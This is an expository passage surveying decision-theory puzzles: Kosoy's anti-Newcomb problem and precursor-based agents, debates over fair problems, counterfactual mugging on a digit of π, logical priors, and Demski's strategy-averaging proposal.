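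One critic of UDT objected that both problems are too improbable for him to meaningfully estimate the ratio of their probabilities. A defender replied that causal decision theorists only hide this difficulty by assigning probability 1 to whichever problem they face. They take both boxes for any p, which is the wrong policy if Newcomb's problem is more common. The critic then jokingly proposed the theory that maximises the expected lifetime utility of everyone who follows it, which is optimal by definition, though he had no idea what it recommends.

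Agents without a prior have the same difficulty. A utility-only agent needs a way to rank the two policies, and so does a proof-based agent that has proved all four results in the table. Maximin does choose a policy, but only because a worst case of $1,000 is better than a worst case of nothing. An infra-Bayesian agent that treats the two problems as separate hypotheses must give each a probability.

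### A predictor that simulates somebody else

In Kosoy's anti-Newcomb problem, Omega fills the opaque box if a UDT agent in the player's place would take only that box, regardless of who is actually playing. A UDT player runs the same program that Omega simulates, so it faces the equivalent of Newcomb's problem, takes one box, and gets $1,000,000. Any other player also finds the opaque box full, and can take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

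A proof-based agent also takes only the opaque box, and gets the million, if it can prove that Omega's simulation returns the same answer as its own program. A maximin or utility-only agent with a different program takes both boxes, because doing so yields more money whatever the opaque box contains.

A UDT agent that foresaw this problem would want to rewrite itself as some other kind of agent. The theorems of Demski and colleagues on self-modification do not rule this out, because they assume that a policy's expected utility depends only on the outward behaviour it leads to. That assumption fails here, since a UDT agent that takes both boxes finds one of them empty, while a rewritten agent that also takes both finds that box full.

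Kosoy thinks that UDT agents go wrong because they locate themselves by their source code and treat everything that runs the same code as under their control. She proposes that an agent instead locate itself by its *precursor*, the programmer or program that built it. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, supposing that the precursor built an agent with that policy. The UDT agent in Omega's simulation did not come from this precursor, so the supposition shouldn't affect what the player expects to find in the box, and the player takes both boxes.

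The connection can still return if Omega simulates an agent that uses Kosoy's rule and the player suspects that its precursor built such an agent, because a supposition about the precursor's output then becomes evidence about the simulation. To avoid this, Kosoy has the player imagine that its precursor built a lookup table, a fixed list of responses that involves no reasoning. A realistic agent would need an astronomically large table, so she also describes a version that uses programs with a time limit.

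Suppose Omega simulates whatever the correct decision theory turns out to be. Kosoy thinks that agents who follow this theory should take both boxes and get $1,000. Their precursor cannot change what Omega simulates, so it would gain nothing by building a different kind of agent. One of her readers replied that the followers of the correct theory are the only agents whose choice controls what is in the box. They could all take one box and get $1,000,000, although everyone else would then get $1,001,000. The two reach different answers because Kosoy asks what a rational precursor should build, while her critic asks which choice brings the agent more money.

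Another reader worried that agents who locate themselves by origin would fail to cooperate with copies that came from somewhere else. Kosoy accepted this when the resemblance is a coincidence, because a precursor would then have no reason to want cooperation. Dai raised a problem closer to Agent Simulates Predictor. A powerful agent could simulate its own precursor and find out what it built, and would then know that every other supposition about what the precursor built is false. Kosoy tentatively answered that the agent should form its expectations using only as much computing power as the precursor had.

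### Are these problems unfair?

Many people think that such problems show nothing about decision theories, since for any algorithm, one can invent a problem that punishes it. One of Kosoy's readers imagined a world in which a proton beam destroys every computer that starts to run the algorithm.

Kosoy agrees that the proton beam is unfair because it responds to the algorithm rather than the decision. In her own problem, the simulated agent is fixed in advance and each player's reward depends only on that player's choice. She also considers a harder case, in which Omega simulates the correct decision theory and penalises the player for making the same choice. If the theory is deterministic, its followers are always penalised. But if it picks at random among k options, every player is penalised with probability 1/k, so nobody does better than its followers.

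Omega could instead compare how often the player and the simulated agent choose each option, and penalise a close match. To avoid this, Kosoy gives the player and its copies a secret random password that Omega doesn't know. A critic objected that Omega is then no longer a true predictor. Kosoy replied that the remaining problems include Newcomb's problem and many others that causal decision theory gets wrong.

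The charge of unfairness is stronger against Agent Simulates Predictor, because the predictor's success depends on how the agent reaches its decision. Chris Leong raises this in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* Yudkowsky and Soares had called Newcomb's problem fair because the prediction depends only on what the agent decides. Slepnev replied to Leong that he had defined three essentially equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT, and that Agent Simulates Predictor fits none of them. He had not managed to define such a class for ordinary programs without oracles.

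Dai saw little use in a definition that excludes the problem. He regards it as a simplified model of real bargaining, and thinks an agent may be able to solve it without doing worse on other problems. Leong suspected that doing well on it means doing badly on others. Dai answered that an agent could first identify the kind of problem it faces and then apply the theory that suits it. But the agent would have to classify problems correctly, and one policy may have to serve for several problems at once, as with Newcomb's problem and its opposite.

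Another reply to Leong makes the problem look fairer by supposing that it is repeated over many rounds and that the predictor learns from each one. She will eventually learn to predict any stable policy, whatever code produces it, so in the long run only the policy matters. But a predictor who meets the agent only once has no earlier rounds to learn from.

### A digit of π in place of the coin

Omega can also run the counterfactual mugging by looking up the 10,000th digit of π after the decimal point instead of flipping a coin. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid had the digit been even. The digit is 8, so Omega asks for the $100.

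An agent that has not calculated the digit, and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5, expects a policy of paying to earn $4,950 on average, the same as with the coin. So it would want any machine it builds to pay. But the machine may have calculated the digit by the time Omega asks. In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, Slepnev compares the machine's position to being asked to pay because 2 + 2 = 4.

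A utility-only agent now has to rank a combined outcome that includes an impossible world. Paying leads to $10,000 if the digit is odd and −$100 if it is even, but the digit isn't odd in any possible world. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent lists execution histories of programs, and a program that calculates this digit has only one possible history. If the agent lists only possible histories, paying just loses $100, so it refuses. To justify paying, it has to put a value on a history that contradicts arithmetic. Dai's formula allows for such histories by giving them probabilities, but the probability of an odd digit drops to zero once the agent has calculated the digit.

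A proof-based agent refuses for a similar reason. Its world can be written as follows:

```
def world():
    if digit(10000) is odd:
        return 10000 if agent() == pay else 0
    return -100 if agent() == pay else 0
```

PA proves that the digit is 8, so it proves that paying yields −100 and refusing yields 0. If these proofs exceed the agent's length limit, the agent may find no proof about either action, but it never finds a proof that paying is worth $4,950.

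Slepnev has suggested that the problem originates in arithmetic itself. A theory such as PA is "already updateful", because later proofs can use any sentence it has already proved. Once PA has proved that the digit is 8, nothing in the theory preserves the earlier ignorance about the digit. He thought that building updateless reasoning on PA might therefore be futile, but had no idea what could replace ordinary logic.

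Functional decision theorists need impossible suppositions even when they aren't betting on a digit of π, since they suppose that their algorithm returns an output it does not return. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why they do not instead suppose that they are the kind of agent who makes a different choice, which could have been true. This might work for suppositions about one's own choice, but it doesn't help with bets on π, because the 10,000th digit is even and could not have been odd, whatever kind of agent is betting.

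### What Omega would have to predict

If the digit had been odd, Omega would have needed to know what the agent would do on an even one. An agent that checks the digit would discover that it was odd, so it is unclear what Omega should predict. Nesov proposed that Omega edits the agent's program. It finds the part that calculates whether the digit is odd, replaces the result with its opposite, and runs the rest.

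Dai asked whether Omega could do the same with the claim that 0 is odd. Nesov thought so, though the surgery would be harder because that claim affects so much else. Dai concluded that there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if 1 were even, and that Omega's verdict must depend on details of its own program. The question does have an answer if Omega predicts only what the agent would do if it were *told* that the digit is even, since Omega can run the agent's program with that message as input. Alternatively, an agent that knows Omega edits programs can reason that it may be the edited version. It then has no reason to trust its own calculation and should act as if it did not know the digit.

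Slepnev welcomed a reader's suggestion that Omega should compare proof lengths. Omega should predict payment when "if the digit is even, the agent pays" has a much shorter proof than "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", even though both statements are true when the digit is odd. But if the digit can be calculated in very few steps, its oddness may be easier to prove than anything about the agent. A reader asked why an agent should lose money because of that. One reply was that such a digit is too easy to calculate to serve as a coin, because nobody would have been uncertain enough about it to commit to paying.

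Omega's motives also matter more than they do with a coin. It could look up the digits first and choose one that lets it collect $100. Nesov stipulates that it does not, but an agent would need evidence of this. One commenter would pay even when the bet is on an obvious fact, if he could verify that Omega had honestly tried to choose the question at random. Omega could, for example, toss a coin to decide whether an odd or an even digit wins. The bet is then fair for any digit, but it again depends on an ordinary coin toss.

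Maximin agents refuse to pay, as they do with the coin. An infra-Bayesian agent might pay if it treated calculating the digit as an observation. Before the calculation, it could give an odd digit a probability of 0.5, and its update rule would then preserve the $5,000 that the odd case contributes. This is an argument by analogy, because Appel's theorem concerns what an agent observes in its environment, not what it proves.

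A UDT agent pays if it also has a prior over mathematical facts that it never revises. Slepnev considers such a *logical prior*, which would express how much the agent's designer cares about worlds with different mathematics. One reader objected that this confuses a description with the thing described, because people care about structures, not the statements that describe them. The designer would also have to assign a probability to every mathematical statement without using the proofs that would settle it.

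### Averaging over many digits

Demski's proposal in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* avoids impossible worlds by treating the problem as one of a series. Omega plays the game with consecutive digits of π, about half of which are odd. Always paying earns an average of $4,950 per round, while always refusing earns $0.

The agent has a finite list of strategies and a tolerance ε. Before each decision, it calculates what each strategy would have earned on average so far. It keeps its current strategy until another is ahead by more than ε, then switches. Demski proves that if every strategy has a long-run average, and any two strategies that eventually agree have the same average, then the agent's long-run average also exists and no strategy on the list beats it by more than ε.

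For the proof, Demski also assumes a reliable method for working out what another strategy would have earned, which avoids the five-and-ten problem as well. The guarantee does not cover cases in which an early mistake has permanent effects, because the agent ignores such effects when it chooses.

The agent pays only if the series includes enough odd digits. If someone describes the same request as one of a series in which every digit is even, always paying averages −$100, so the agent refuses. With a tolerance near zero, it pays when the share of odd digits is above 1/101, the threshold for heads in the original problem. Demski acknowledges that the series plays a role similar to UDT's prior. He suggests choosing a broad series unless there is a reason not to, but doubts that anyone will find a universal one.

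Demski's later method of choosing a policy early does not need a series. The agent pays if the digit is still too hard for it to calculate when it chooses its policy. To pay on easier digits, it has to choose earlier, when its other beliefs are also less reliable. Some researchers would rather have agents update fully on what they calculate and commit in advance if they ever expect a bet of this kind.

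### Slepnev's list

In 2010, a reader asked which problems in decision theory remained open, and Slepnev named five. Thirteen years later, Dai commented that four were definitely still open and that he was unsure about the other.

Two of the four are Agent Simulates Predictor and the game in which a person demands $9 of $10 from a superintelligence that will predict the demand and settle for $1. Dai attributes both to the stronger player calculating what the weaker one has done and then making the best response. The general case, in which any two agents know each other's source code and have partly conflicting interests, is also open.

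The remaining case concerns a group of agents who follow timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, and a single causal decision theorist whom nobody can identify. They are paired at random to play prisoner's dilemmas. Suppose there are 99 timeless agents, and that each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A timeless agent who cooperates gets 2·98/99, or about 1.98, on average. If all the timeless agents defected, each would get 1, so they cooperate. The causal theorist defects and gets 3. She therefore has good reason not to become like the others, and Dai asks how anyone can know that they are not in her position.

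Dai was unsure about a choice between $5 and $10 in which the agent also receives $1, whichever it chooses, if anyone ever proves that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Taking the $10 is obviously better, but an agent that looks for the exact utility of each action may never find those values. Nesov suggested letting the agent use proofs that the $5 option is worth either 5 or 6 and the $10 option either 10 or 11.

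A reader then changed the bonuses. Option A pays $5, plus $6 if anyone ever proves that P ≠ NP, a conjecture in computer science that most experts believe. Option B pays $10, plus $5 if anyone ever proves that P = NP. A is worth $5 or $11 and B is worth $10 or $15, so the ranges overlap. Maximin selects B. The reader thought A was probably better, but if there is no chance of a proof that P = NP, A has the higher expected value only when the probability of a proof that P ≠ NP is above 5/6.
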